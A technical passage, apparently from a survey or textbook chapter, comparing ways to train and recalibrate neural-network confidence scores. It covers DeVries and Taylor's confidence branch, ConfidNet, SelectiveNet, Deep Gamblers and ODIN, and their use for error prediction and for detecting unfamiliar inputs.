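Jaeger and colleagues measured the ECE of many confidence scores in their benchmark, FD-Shifts. The table compares c with the maximum softmax probability. iWildCam contains automatic-camera photographs of wild animals and is much harder than CIFAR-10 or SVHN's house numbers. The last three rows add images from classes that the CIFAR-10 network had never seen, so any answer it gives for them is wrong.

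| Test images | ECE of c | ECE of maximum softmax probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| SVHN | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| iWildCam | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 and unseen classes, first set | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 and unseen classes, second set | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10 and unseen classes, third set | 0.04 | 0.35 |

On the two easy datasets, c is clearly the worse calibrated score. ECE does not directly show whether c is too high or too low, because it uses the absolute value of the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin. For a bin with an average score of 0.7, an accuracy of 0.6 would add as much to ECE as an accuracy of 0.8.

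For SVHN, however, we can work out the direction of the miscalibration. No score exceeds 1, so a bin's average score can exceed its accuracy by at most the bin's error rate. Across all bins, overconfidence can therefore add at most the overall error rate to the ECE. DeVries and Taylor's networks misclassified about 3% of SVHN's test images. If the network in FD-Shifts was about as accurate, overconfidence accounts for at most 0.03 of the ECE of 0.16, and scores that are too low account for at least 0.13. On CIFAR-10, with an error rate of about 5%, underconfidence accounts for at least half of the ECE of 0.10.

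The calculation predicts this for easy datasets. It also correctly predicts a larger ECE for SVHN, which has fewer errors. The idealised network above would have an ECE of 0.11 with 4% errors and 0.15 with 3%. Its assumptions were invented, so the close match to the measured figures is partly luck, but the direction and rough size are right. The better result on iWildCam also fits, since a harder dataset has more mistakes to use the budget on. This is weaker evidence, because by the same reasoning c could be too high on a dataset with very many errors.

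Comparing the columns requires some caution because two scores in the benchmark may come from different classifiers, since a network has a c only if it was trained with a confidence branch. Part of a difference in ECE can therefore come from the classifiers' different mistakes. This matters little for a gap like SVHN's but could matter for iWildCam's. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that ECE can be unreliable on small test sets. They also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. It needs no bins, but it mixes calibration with accuracy, so a more accurate classifier can get a better Brier score without being better calibrated.

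Some of c's apparent advantage in the last three rows may be real. An ordinary classifier often makes a confident mistake on an image from an unknown class by giving it a high top probability. If c is lower on those images, the improvement is due to c.

Confidence scores that are too low for familiar images can look better calibrated when the test set also includes images from unseen classes, which the classifier always gets wrong. Suppose 100 familiar images have a confidence score c of 0.6 and the classifier is right about 95 of them. The score is too low by 0.35. If 60 images from unseen classes also get a score of 0.6, the classifier is right about 95 of 160 images, or 59%, and the gap almost disappears, even though the score does not distinguish the two kinds of image. With 300 unseen-class images, accuracy would drop to 24% and the score would be far too high. A low expected calibration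 error (ECE) on such a mixture depends on how many unfamiliar images the researcher chose to add, and a user has no reason to expect the same share.

### Turning c into a probability

If c ranks predictions well but has the wrong scale, recalibrating it on held-out labelled examples can correct the scale. Held-out sets are usually small, so *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, recommends simple functions that cannot overfit them.

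Platt scaling is among the simplest. It is a logistic regression that predicts from the score whether the prediction is correct. For a confidence branch, the natural input is the logit s = log(c / (1 − c)), the number that the branch computes before the sigmoid. The function is

probability of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

and the fit chooses a and b.

Platt scaling suits c well. The formula c* = λ / (λ + e) gives s = log λ − log e. When errors are rare, −log e is almost the same as the log-odds of being right, so those log-odds are approximately s − log λ. Platt scaling can match this with a = 1 and b = −log λ. Fitting b accounts for λ, so a developer doesn't need to know the value of λ at the end of training.

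As an example, suppose each of the three groups in the first column of the table of set-ups has 1,000 held-out predictions. The model is right on 990 of the predictions with a c of 0.91, 900 of those with 0.50, and 500 of those with 0.17. The best fit is a = 1.29 and b = 2.10. A c of 0.50 has a logit of 0, so it becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−2.10)), or 0.89. The other two scores become 0.99 and 0.51. The conversion reduces the average gap between score and accuracy from 0.27 to less than 0.01. The function also converts scores that did not occur in the held-out data. For example, a new image with a c of 0.30 has a logit of −0.85 and gets a probability of 0.73.

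Temperature scaling, which divides logits by a fitted constant, is the standard way to calibrate class probabilities, but it would not work on this branch. When c is 0.5, s is zero, so dividing s by a constant leaves c at 0.5. The first scores to fix are those at 0.5, where accuracy is 90%, and only the added constant b can change them.

Isotonic regression assumes less than Platt scaling about the shape of the curve that maps scores to probabilities. *Post Hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2021) describes it as dividing the scores into intervals and fitting a function that is constant within each interval and never decreases as the score rises. Suppose that 80 of 100 held-out predictions scored around 0.40 are right, but only 76 of 100 scored around 0.45. Isotonic regression merges the two intervals and gives both a probability of 0.78. It can fit curves that Platt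 scaling would miss, but it needs enough examples in each interval to estimate an accuracy.

Both methods leave the ranking almost unchanged. When a is positive, Platt scaling preserves the ranking exactly, because a higher c always gives a higher probability. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) relies on this property to correct the scores of models that answer questions about medical images. Isotonic regression creates ties, such as the one between 0.40 and 0.45 in the example, and these can slightly raise or lower the AUROC. Recalibrating a separate confidence score does not affect accuracy either. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) applied Platt scaling, isotonic regression and two other methods to language models, and the answers stayed the same because the methods change only the scores.

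Recalibration can greatly improve scores with a very poor scale. *BAS* (2026) tested isotonic regression on five language models answering short factual questions. The models had been so overconfident that their ECE was typically between 0.6 and 0.9, and recalibration reduced it to a few hundredths. The paper varied the number of held-out examples for only one model, and a fairly small set was enough for most of the gain.

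The same experiment shows that a score with a low ECE can still be of little use. The paper also uses a decision-based measure that penalizes overconfidence severely. Recalibration raised it to barely above zero, from −2.97 to 0.02 for Llama-3.3-70B and from −3.86 to 0.001 for GPT-4o-mini. This is probably because a model that is usually wrong gets mostly low scores after recalibration, which are accurate but give a user few answers to act on. Only a score that better separates right answers from wrong ones could change that.

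### Recalibration when the data change

A recalibration function takes only the score as input. In the worked example it turns every 0.50 into 0.89, because 90% of the held-out predictions with that score were right. If another hospital uses the network and only 70% of such predictions are right there, the function still returns 0.89. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) makes the general point that recalibration corrects the scale on familiar data but does not help a model detect unfamiliar inputs, so the model can still give high calibrated scores to wrong predictions.

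Recalibration could even make matters worse for c. Its scores on CIFAR-10 are mostly too low, so a function fitted to familiar images will raise them. The function will also raise the scores of images from unseen classes that scored the same, which would remove part of the advantage in the last three rows of the FD-Shifts table. A developer therefore has to decide which mixture of inputs the probabilities should describe.

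Roschewitz and colleagues studied this choice for ordinary class probabilities. They trained 420 models on eight image tasks, including mammograms, chest X-rays, tissue samples and wildlife photographs, and tested them under realistic changes such as a new scanner, a different staining procedure or another location. The most effective change to recalibration was adding irrelevant images to the held-out set. They used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the familiar images, and this improved calibration on the changed data, even for medical tasks.

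The recalibration methods did not differ significantly once the added images were accounted for. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for changing data. The contents of the held-out set may therefore matter more than the function a developer fits to it.

On several datasets, however, the methods that were best calibrated on changed data were noticeably worse on familiar data. This is hard to avoid if the function has only one score to work with, because lowering the probability attached to a given score helps where errors have become more common and hurts where they have not. The opposite advice applied to ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. Adding textures often made their calibration worse, and it was better to recalibrate each network on familiar images before averaging.

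Roschewitz and colleagues did not test confidence branches. Textures might help less with c if a branch already gives them low scores, because the function would learn little about middle and high scores, where dangerous mistakes occur.

### Training the output on correctness

An alternative is to train the extra output on right and wrong answers from the start. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* for language models that were learning to solve mathematics problems. During that training, a program checks each answer, so every attempt has a label of 1 or 0. The researchers fed the language model's internal activations to a small separate network and trained its single output to minimise the squared difference from the label.

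For a group of similar attempts with error rate e, the average squared difference is (1 − e)(1 − c)² + e·c², which is smallest when c = 1 − e. No λ or budget distorts this output's scale, so its best value is the probability of being right.

Even so, the average ECE on five sets of mathematics problems was 0.096, about the same as for DeVries and Taylor's c on CIFAR-10. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the result shows that a loss with the right minimum does not guarantee calibration on new problems. The scores still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.896.

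Ni and colleagues also tried a finer target. They labeled each correct answer with the model's success rate on that question and each wrong answer with 0. This is meant to separate reliable successes from lucky ones, but, as with the hint loss, the output is no longer the probability that the answer is correct. If the model solves a question 70% of the time and the small network cannot tell the model's correct answers from its wrong ones, the network's best output is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49.

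Ni and colleagues' method also helps with a problem that confidence branches have, which is too few mistakes to learn from. A language model makes many errors early in training and fewer later, and they kept the early attempts as training examples for the small network. Its scores were better than those of an identical network trained only on the finished model's attempts, with the same questions and number of answers.

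## Other ways to train a confidence output

DeVries and Taylor train c through a balance between the hint and the penalty, without specifying a target value for each image, so its scale is hard to interpret. Other methods give the extra output a more explicit target, which determines what the number means, at least on the training data.

### The probability of the true class

A classifier that mistakes a dog for a cat might give "cat" a probability of 0.8, "dog" 0.15 and "fox" 0.05. The maximum softmax probability of 0.8 looks confident, so the true-class probability of 0.15 would be a much better warning. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed the true-class probability as a target for confidence in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*. Since the true class of a new image is unknown, they trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate this probability.

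The exact true-class probability would reveal most errors. If it is above 1/2, the other classes share less than 1/2, so the prediction must be correct. With K classes, the probabilities sum to 1, so the largest is at least 1/K. If the true class has a probability below 1/K, it cannot be the top class, and the prediction must be wrong.

With K classes, the prediction can be right or wrong when the true class has a probability between 1/K and 1/2. For example, a true class with a probability of 0.4 is predicted if the other two classes have 0.35 and 0.25, but not if they have 0.6 and 0. With 1,000 classes, this range runs from 0.001 to 0.5. On CIFAR-10, Corbière and colleagues found that right and wrong predictions hardly overlapped within it. They suggest this is because overconfident networks give one class nearly all the probability, which leaves the true class close to either 1 or 0.

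The guarantees do not carry over to ConfidNet's output, because it is only an estimate. A score of 0.6 can accompany a wrong prediction.

ConfidNet's loss is the average squared difference between its output and the true-class probability. For a group of images that it cannot tell apart, the best output is the group's average true-class probability. This equals the group's accuracy if the classifier is always certain, but otherwise the two can differ. For example, if a calibrated two-class classifier gives its prediction a probability of 0.9, the true class gets 0.9 in 90% of cases and 0.1 in the rest, so ConfidNet's best output is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This is below the classifier's accuracy of 0.9, but much closer to it than the 0.42 that the hint method gives for the same classifier when λ is 0.1.

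Corbière and colleagues train an ordinary classifier, freeze it, and then train ConfidNet in two stages. In the first stage, they train only ConfidNet, which takes the features from the classifier's second-to-last layer and passes them through five fully connected layers, ending in a sigmoid. In the second, they copy the classifier's earlier layers and adjust the copy together with ConfidNet. The original classifier stays the same, so adding the confidence score doesn't reduce its accuracy, but running the copy roughly doubles the computation for each new image.

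Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiments with five runs each in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*. The table compares how well ConfidNet and the maximum softmax probability separate right from wrong predictions. AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve for finding errors.

| Dataset and network | AUPR, maximum softmax | AUPR, ConfidNet | AUROC, maximum softmax | AUROC, ConfidNet |
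| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 47.25% | 59.72% | 97.28% | 97.89% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 36.08% | 45.45% | 98.49% | 98.72% |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 46.20% | 48.64% | 92.93% | 93.15% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 48.37% | 53.72% | 91.18% | 92.05% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.30% | 73.55% | 85.85% | 87.17% |

ConfidNet is better in every row, but it improves AUROC by at most 1.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, all of the gain in AUPR came from the copied layers, since ConfidNet without them also scored 71.30%. Corbière and colleagues report that ConfidNet still found errors better than an ensemble of two classifiers, which is a fairer comparison given the extra computation. ConfidNet beat Monte Carlo dropout less consistently. Dropout, which averages many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, had a lower average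 selective risk on CIFAR-100, for example.

### Correct or wrong

A more obvious target for the confidence output is 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 when it is wrong. With binary cross-entropy as the loss, the best output for a group of similar images is the group's accuracy, as the earlier comparison with the hint loss showed. For the two-class classifier above, the best output is 0.9, compared with 0.82 for ConfidNet. A network that gave the best outputs on new data would be calibrated without recalibration.

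But training minimises the loss on the training images, where the classifier makes fewer mistakes. The CIFAR-100 classifier of Corbière and colleagues was right on 95.56% of its training images and only 65.96% of held-out ones. An output that fits the training outcomes well will average about 0.96 on those images. If it scores new images similarly, those scores will be about 30 percentage points too high on average. ConfidNet has much the same problem, because the true-class probability is also inflated on images the classifier has already fitted.

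The shortage of training errors is a problem here too. If the classifier gets 99.9% of its training images right, a constant output of 0.999 already reduces the average loss to 0.008, so learning to recognise the few errors can lower it very little further.

Training the confidence output on held-out images would avoid the bias, but the classifier may not make more errors on them. When Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the data, its AUPR fell from 59.72% to 38.22% on the simplest MNIST network and rose only from 73.55% to 73.82% on CIFAR-100. With 66% accuracy on a held-out tenth of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images, the classifier makes about 1,700 errors, compared with about 2,000 on the other 45,000, where its accuracy is 96%. Holding out more data would leave less for training the classifier. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*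 (2024) describes two methods that nevertheless hold out half the data, training the classifier on one half and using the other to learn where it makes mistakes.

Corbière and colleagues also compared training ConfidNet on the true-class probability with training it on correct-or-wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, its AUPR was 49.94% with the true-class probability and 47.95% with the labels, against 45.36% for the maximum softmax probability. On SVHN, the two targets gave 50.72% and 50.00%. The CIFAR-10 difference is much larger than ConfidNet's variation between runs in the later experiments, but the SVHN difference is within that variation. They attribute the improvement to the true-class probability being more informative when errors are scarce. For example, a correct prediction with a true-class probability of 0.55 was nearly an error, but it gets the same label of 1 as any other correct prediction.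 AUPR depends only on how the scores rank predictions, so the comparison does not show which target gives better-calibrated scores.

They also tried dividing the true-class probability by the maximum softmax probability. This ratio is 1 for every correct prediction and below 1 for every error, so it removes the uncertain range. Training on the ratio gave an AUPR of 48.78% on CIFAR-10, lower than training on the plain true-class probability. On CamVid, a set of street scenes in which every pixel is a training example, the ratio gave 51.35% and the plain probability gave 50.51%. The ratio doesn't distinguish between correct predictions, but this matters less when there are many errors to learn from.

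Both targets did badly on ImageNet. Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, trained confidence networks for a vision transformer that was right on 83.9% of the validation images. With correct-or-wrong labels and cross-entropy, the AUROC was only 52%, so the scores barely separated right from wrong predictions. With the true-class probability as the target, the AUROC was 60%. The network trained on correct-or-wrong labels also scored 99.98% of the wrong predictions above 0.5, but that alone need not be a fault, because a calibrated score should be above 0.5 whenever the classifier is more likely to be right than wrong.

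Luo and colleagues attribute the failure to correct predictions outnumbering wrong ones, and to the difficulty of telling the two apart on such varied images. They replaced cross-entropy with a loss whose penalty is up to 20 for high confidence in a wrong prediction but at most 2.4 for low confidence in a correct one. This raised the AUROC to 74%. With such unequal penalties, the output no longer estimates the probability of being correct, because the best output for a group of predictions no longer equals the group's accuracy. Their main ImageNet comparison leaves out the maximum softmax probability, which the classifier already provides, so it does not show that their method improves on that baseline. On CIFAR-10, where they included it, their method's AUROC was 92.2% and the baseline's was 91.5%.

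### The size of the loss

An extra output can also estimate how large the loss on a prediction will be. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to Yoo and Kweon (2019), who used predicted losses to choose which data to label next. DeVries and Taylor's second network for skin lesions similarly predicted the quality of an outline.

For an ordinary classifier, the loss is the negative logarithm of the true-class probability, so loss prediction and ConfidNet use the same quantity on different scales. Loss prediction gives confident mistakes more weight. Suppose the extra output has the same value for two images whose true-class probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. ConfidNet's best output is the average probability, 0.5. The best predicted loss is the average loss, 2.31, which corresponds to a probability of 0.10.

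A classifier already provides an estimate of its own loss. Suppose it predicts that a patient has a disease with probability p, and y is 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise. If p is the true chance, the squared loss (y − p)² averages p(1 − p). Gollakota and colleagues asked when a trained loss predictor can be more accurate than this self-estimate.

For example, a classifier might give every patient in a group a probability of 0.8 when 80% of them have the disease. It is calibrated on the group as a whole, and its estimate of its own loss is 0.16. But suppose half the patients come from a hospital where 95% have the disease, and half from one where 65% do. The average losses at the two hospitals are then 0.07 and 0.25. A loss predictor that can identify the hospital can learn these values and predict the loss better than the classifier does. The same information would improve the classifier,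 which could give the two groups probabilities of 0.95 and 0.65.

A classifier is multicalibrated if its probabilities match frequencies within many such subgroups as well as overall. The connection with loss prediction comes from an identity:

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(y − p)

The left side is the error in the classifier's estimate of its own loss. The right side contains y − p, the error in its probability. Anything that predicts the first error can therefore help predict the second, and show where the classifier's probabilities are too high or too low.

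Gollakota and colleagues turned this into a theorem for two-class problems. Let A be the largest reduction in mean squared error that any loss predictor of a certain kind achieves over the self-estimate. Let M be the multicalibration error, measured with tests built from the same loss predictors. Then

A/2 ≤ M ≤ √A′

where A′ is the largest reduction within a slightly wider set of loss predictors. If M is small, no loss predictor of that kind can do much better than the classifier's own estimate. If M is large, some predictor in the wider set can.

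At p = 0.5, the squared loss is 0.25 whatever the outcome, so a classifier that always outputs 0.5 predicts its own squared loss perfectly, even if 90% of the patients have the disease.

For a network with a separate confidence output, the theorem implies that either the output adds little information beyond the class probabilities or the classifier could be better. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the result to correct-or-wrong targets. For these targets, the classifier's own estimate of its chance of error is one minus the maximum softmax probability, so the theory applies directly to the usual baseline.

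Confidence outputs can still be useful under this theory. For example, a hospital that cannot retrain its classifier may have patient histories that the classifier never received, which a loss predictor can use. Training an extra output may also change the features that the classifier learns. An image segmentation model may not estimate the quality of its own segmentations, so a confidence output can provide that estimate. However, a loss predictor can lower squared error just by correcting the scale of overconfident probabilities, so a lower squared error does not guarantee a better ranking.

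Gollakota and colleagues tested the theory on tables of bank-customer data, with six types of classifier and four types of loss predictor. The worse a classifier's calibration was in its worst subgroup, the more a loss predictor improved on the classifier's own estimate of its loss. The improvement was negligible for logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks, which were already well calibrated. They did not test large image networks, which often fit their training data almost perfectly and may leave more room for improvement.

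### Choosing what to answer

If a system will abstain on a fixed share of inputs, it doesn't necessarily need a probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trained a network to choose which inputs to answer at a given coverage, such as 80%. It has three outputs:

- The prediction output gives the answer.
- The selection output g is a number between 0 and 1, and the network answers only if g is above a threshold.
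- The auxiliary output makes a second prediction, which is used only during training.

Let ℓ be the loss of the prediction output on one image and T the target coverage. During training, the coverage is the average of g over the images, and the selective risk is the average of ℓ × g divided by the coverage. The full loss is

L = ½ × [selective risk + 32 × max(0, T − coverage)²] + ½ × auxiliary loss

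The selective risk gives little weight to images with a low g, so the network can reduce it by lowering g on hard images. The penalty stops the network from rejecting too many images. The auxiliary loss weights every image equally. Geifman and El-Yaniv found this loss essential because without it, the network concentrates on part of the training set before it has learned good features, and overfits to the wrong images.

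The loss pushes g towards 1 or 0. Raising g on one image lowers the selective risk if that image's loss is below the current average, and it also reduces the penalty whenever coverage is too low. At 80% coverage, a shortfall of one percentage point makes it worth accepting images whose loss is up to about 0.5 above the average. The best g is 1 for images below this cut-off and 0 for images above it, so a g of 0.5 doesn't mean the prediction has an even chance of being right.

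With a threshold of 0.5, coverage on new images missed the target. A network trained for 75% coverage on CIFAR-10 answered 80.2% of the test images, and one trained for 95% answered 91.0%. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this by choosing the threshold on held-out images, which need no labels because coverage does not depend on whether the predictions are correct. By their formula, 5,000 images are enough to bring coverage within two percentage points of the target with 95% confidence.

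The table gives their selective risks, as percentages of the answered images, after this adjustment.

| Dataset | Coverage | Maximum softmax | SelectiveNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% |
| SVHN | 95% | 1.39% | 1.40% |
| SVHN | 80% | 0.61% | 0.53% |
| Cats vs. Dogs | 80% | 0.68% | 0.35% |

SelectiveNet is usually better, but the differences are small in absolute terms. On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, it made about 69 errors on the 8,000 images it answered, compared with 84 for the maximum softmax probability. It also works for predicting numbers, where there is no softmax. On a dataset measuring the strength of concrete, its mean squared error at 70% coverage was 27.9, compared with 33.7 for Monte Carlo dropout.

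Each coverage target needs its own training run. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is a particular drawback for private data, because every additional run can leak more information. The evidence that separate runs are worthwhile is mixed. At 80% coverage on CIFAR-10, the network trained for 90% had a selective risk of 0.79%, slightly lower than the 0.86% of the network trained for 80%. But at 90% coverage, the network trained for 70% had a risk of 2.65%, noticeably higher than the 2.43% of the network trained for 90%. One network may be enough for a range of similar targets.

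### Abstaining as a bet

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, instead added an abstain class to an ordinary classifier. They treat each prediction as a bet on a horse race. The network divides its money among the K classes and a reserve. Money on the correct class pays back o times the stake, money on any other class is lost, and the reserve keeps its value. The loss is

L = −log(p_true + p_abstain / o)

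where softmax makes all K + 1 probabilities sum to 1. The payoff o is a setting that the developer chooses. As in the hint method, withholding confidence reduces the loss on a wrong prediction. Here the cost comes from dividing the abstain probability by o, and there is no separate penalty.

The payoff o sets how likely a prediction must be to be right to justify a bet. If the network picks one class and has a probability a of being right, betting on it makes sense only if a × o is more than 1. That requires a probability above 45% with a payoff of 2.2, or above 17% with a payoff of 6. Liu and colleagues show that only payoffs between 1 and K, the number of classes, are useful. The network should always abstain if the payoff is below 1, and never abstain if it is above K, because it can then make a profit by spreading its money evenly over all the classes.

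The abstain probability has a simple meaning in the same idealised case. Suppose that the error rate is e, mistakes are spread evenly over the other classes, and betting is worthwhile. Maximising the average logarithm of the money returned gives

p_abstain = e × o / (o − 1)

A 10% error rate gives an abstain probability of 0.18 with a payoff of 2.2, and 0.12 with a payoff of 6. Unlike with a confidence branch trained under a budget, the developer knows the setting that fixes the scale, here the payoff o, and can multiply the abstain probability by (o − 1)/o to recover the error rate. When mistakes concentrate on one rival class, the network may bet on both classes, which makes the conversion invalid.

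Liu and colleagues rank inputs by their abstain probability and choose a threshold on a validation set, so the same network can be used at any coverage. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a fixed rule under which the network answers only when the payoff o times the top class probability exceeds the abstain probability. In the idealised case, the network then answers only when its probability of being right is above 2/(o + 1), which is 62.5% for a payoff of 2.2.

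On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues' best single Deep Gamblers network used a payoff of 2.2. Its selective risk was 2.19% at 90% coverage and 0.66% at 80%, compared with 2.43% and 0.86% for SelectiveNet. But it was also the more accurate classifier, with an error rate of 6.12% at full coverage compared with 6.79%. Both methods removed about 64% of their network's error at 90% coverage, and Deep Gamblers removed a slightly larger share at 80%. At 70%, SelectiveNet had the lower selective risk, 0.32% against 0.43%. The published error bars for Deep Gamblers come from networks with neighbouring payoffs rather than repeated runs, so small differences are weak evidence that either method is better.

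Low payoffs can make training fail. On CIFAR-10, networks with payoffs below 6.3 learned to abstain on everything. An untrained network with ten classes is right only 10% of the time, so betting loses money on average unless the payoff is at least 10. With a payoff somewhat below that, the network probably has little time to learn the classes before it learns to always abstain. Liu and colleagues solved the problem by training with ordinary cross-entropy for the first 100 passes through the data.

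They also note that the best abstain probability can be calculated from ordinary class probabilities without training a network for it. They therefore attribute the method's success to better internal features rather than to the abstain output. This agrees with Gollakota and colleagues' theory that an extra output may help the classifier during training but should add little to a good classifier afterwards.

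### Learned noise in regression

DeVries and Taylor discuss a related method for networks that predict numbers, such as distances. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, gave such a network a second output, σ, for the typical size of its error. If μ is the prediction and y the true value, the loss is

L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

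A large σ reduces the first term, much as a hint reduces the loss on a wrong class, but increases the second. For a group of similar inputs, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error, so a σ of 2 metres means a typical error of 2 metres. The method needs no penalty weight because both terms come from the formula for normally distributed errors. It shares two weaknesses with the other methods. A large σ weakens the correction to the prediction, as a large hint does, and σ will be too small if errors are larger on new data than on the training data.

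### The methods compared

| Method | Target of the extra output | Does the classifier train jointly? | Meaning of the output | Known failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hint method | No explicit target; a trade-off between hints and a penalty | Yes | Higher for more accurate groups, on a scale that depends on λ | The scale differs between networks, and scores lose meaning when training errors run out |
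| ConfidNet | Probability of the true class | No | Average true-class probability of similar images | Too low when a calibrated classifier is unsure; few training errors to learn from |
| Correct-or-wrong target | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | Not necessarily | Probability of being right | Too high on new data; almost no ranking ability in the ImageNet test |
| Loss prediction | Size of the loss | Not necessarily | Expected loss | Little to add if the classifier is multicalibrated |
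| SelectiveNet | Whether to answer at a chosen coverage | Yes | Which side of a cut-off the input falls on | Misses its coverage target without adjustment; a separate training run for each target |
| Deep Gamblers | Share of a bet to hold back at payoff o | Yes | Error rate × o / (o − 1) in the simplest case | Can learn to abstain on everything when the payoff is low |
| Learned noise | Squared error of a predicted number | Yes | Typical size of the error | Too small when errors grow on new data |

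## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A network that sorts photographs into animals and vehicles will still choose one of its classes for a picture of a kitchen. DeVries and Taylor used their confidence score c mainly to detect such images. Their detector treats an image as unfamiliar if c is at or below a threshold δ. Only the order of the scores matters, so the detector can work even though c is poorly calibrated.

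### Why c might be low for unfamiliar inputs

The network trains only on familiar images, so the loss does not determine what the confidence score c should be for other inputs. DeVries and Taylor expected low values only by analogy with people, who are generally less confident in unfamiliar situations.

A better explanation is that unfamiliar inputs may produce the same weak feature responses that the branch has learned to associate with mistakes. For example, if Cutout masks a dog's head, the network's features for fur, ears and snouts respond weakly and the classifier often errs, so the branch learns to give such images a low c. An image of a kitchen may also produce weak responses from those features, and would then get a low c too.

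This can fail. For example, in a one-layer branch, the confidence logit s is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Suppose ordinary dogs and ordinary horses both have an s of 4, which gives a c of 0.98. An unknown animal whose features lie halfway between the two also has an s of 4 and a c of 0.98, because s at the midpoint is the average of its values at the ends. The maximum softmax probability does better here. If dogs have a logit of 10 for "dog" and 0 for "horse", and horses the reverse, the unknown animal has 5 for both, and its top probability is at most 0.5. The earlier layers could learn an extra feature that responds to such mixtures, but only if the training data contain enough of them.

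The reasoning behind the theorem by Hein and colleagues also applies to s, so c usually tends to 0 or 1 very far from the training data. Training on familiar images does not determine which. Unlike the maximum softmax probability, which almost always tends to 1, c may therefore correctly tend to 0.

### The original experiments

DeVries and Taylor trained DenseNet, WideResNet and VGG13 networks on SVHN's house numbers or on CIFAR-10, with five runs of each and a budget of 0.3. The unfamiliar images came from TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of objects, and from two collections of scenes, LSUN and iSUN. They shrank the images from all three sources to 32 × 32 pixels, and made two more sets by cutting patches of that size from the TinyImageNet and LSUN images. They then pooled the five sets, 48,925 images in all, so that a single threshold had to work for every set.

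The table gives the share of the pooled images that pass as familiar when 95% of the familiar test images pass (the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate).

| Familiar data | Network | Maximum softmax | c | ODIN | c with preprocessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | DenseNet | 12.2% | 4.2% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| SVHN | WideResNet | 15.7% | 5.3% | 13.4% | 5.2% |
| SVHN | VGG13 | 14.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% | 4.1% |
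| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 40.9% | 28.9% | 7.8% | 16.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 36.1% | 23.3% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG13 | 41.6% | 19.2% | 20.2% | 11.2% |

Plain c beat the maximum softmax probability in all six cases. With VGG13 on CIFAR-10, about 20,400 of the unfamiliar images passed as familiar when the detector used the maximum softmax probability, and about 9,400 when it used c. The AUROC rose from 93.9% to 97.1%. For DenseNet on CIFAR-10, it rose only from 94.1% to 95.3%. The softmax figures come from separate networks without a confidence branch, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the score from that of training on hints.

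Random noise gave less consistent results. On SVHN, c detected nearly all of it. On CIFAR-10, c reduced the false positive rate for uniform noise from 74.9% to 11.7% with DenseNet and from 60.4% to 17.9% with WideResNet. But with VGG13, which had improved the most on real images, the rate rose from 20.7% to 65.7% for uniform noise and from 31.1% to 84.1% for Gaussian noise.

VGG13's noise results look less bad when measured by detection error. This is the average of the share of familiar images rejected and the share of unfamiliar images accepted, at the threshold where that average is lowest. For c on uniform noise it was 7.8%, so the two shares added up to only 15.6%. A stricter threshold would therefore have caught most of the noise, but it would have rejected up to 16% of familiar images instead of 5%. By this measure, c was still worse than the maximum softmax probability. Three networks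 trained on the same data with the same loss thus behaved very differently on inputs far from that data, as one would expect if the loss doesn't determine the scores for such inputs.

### ODIN and input preprocessing

The strongest competing method at the time was ODIN (Out-of-Distribution Detector for Neural Networks), by Liang, Li and Srikant (2018). It works on an ordinary classifier and changes the maximum softmax probability in two ways.

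ODIN first divides the logits by a large temperature T, which DeVries and Taylor set to 1,000. With K classes, the top probability is then approximately

(1/K) × (1 + (largest logit − average logit) / T)

This changes the order of the scores. Suppose one image has logits 20, 15 and 0, and another has logits 8, 0 and 0. Ordinary softmax gives the second a slightly higher top probability, 0.9993 against 0.9933, because the first also has a high logit for another class. ODIN scores the first higher because its largest logit is 8.3 above its average, compared with 5.3 for the second. This ordering makes sense for detecting unfamiliar inputs, since an image with strong evidence for two known classes is ambiguous but probably not unfamiliar.

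The other change is to the image itself. ODIN shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the probability of the predicted class. DeVries and Taylor adapted this step to their own score:

x̃ = x − ε × sign(slope of −log c with respect to x)

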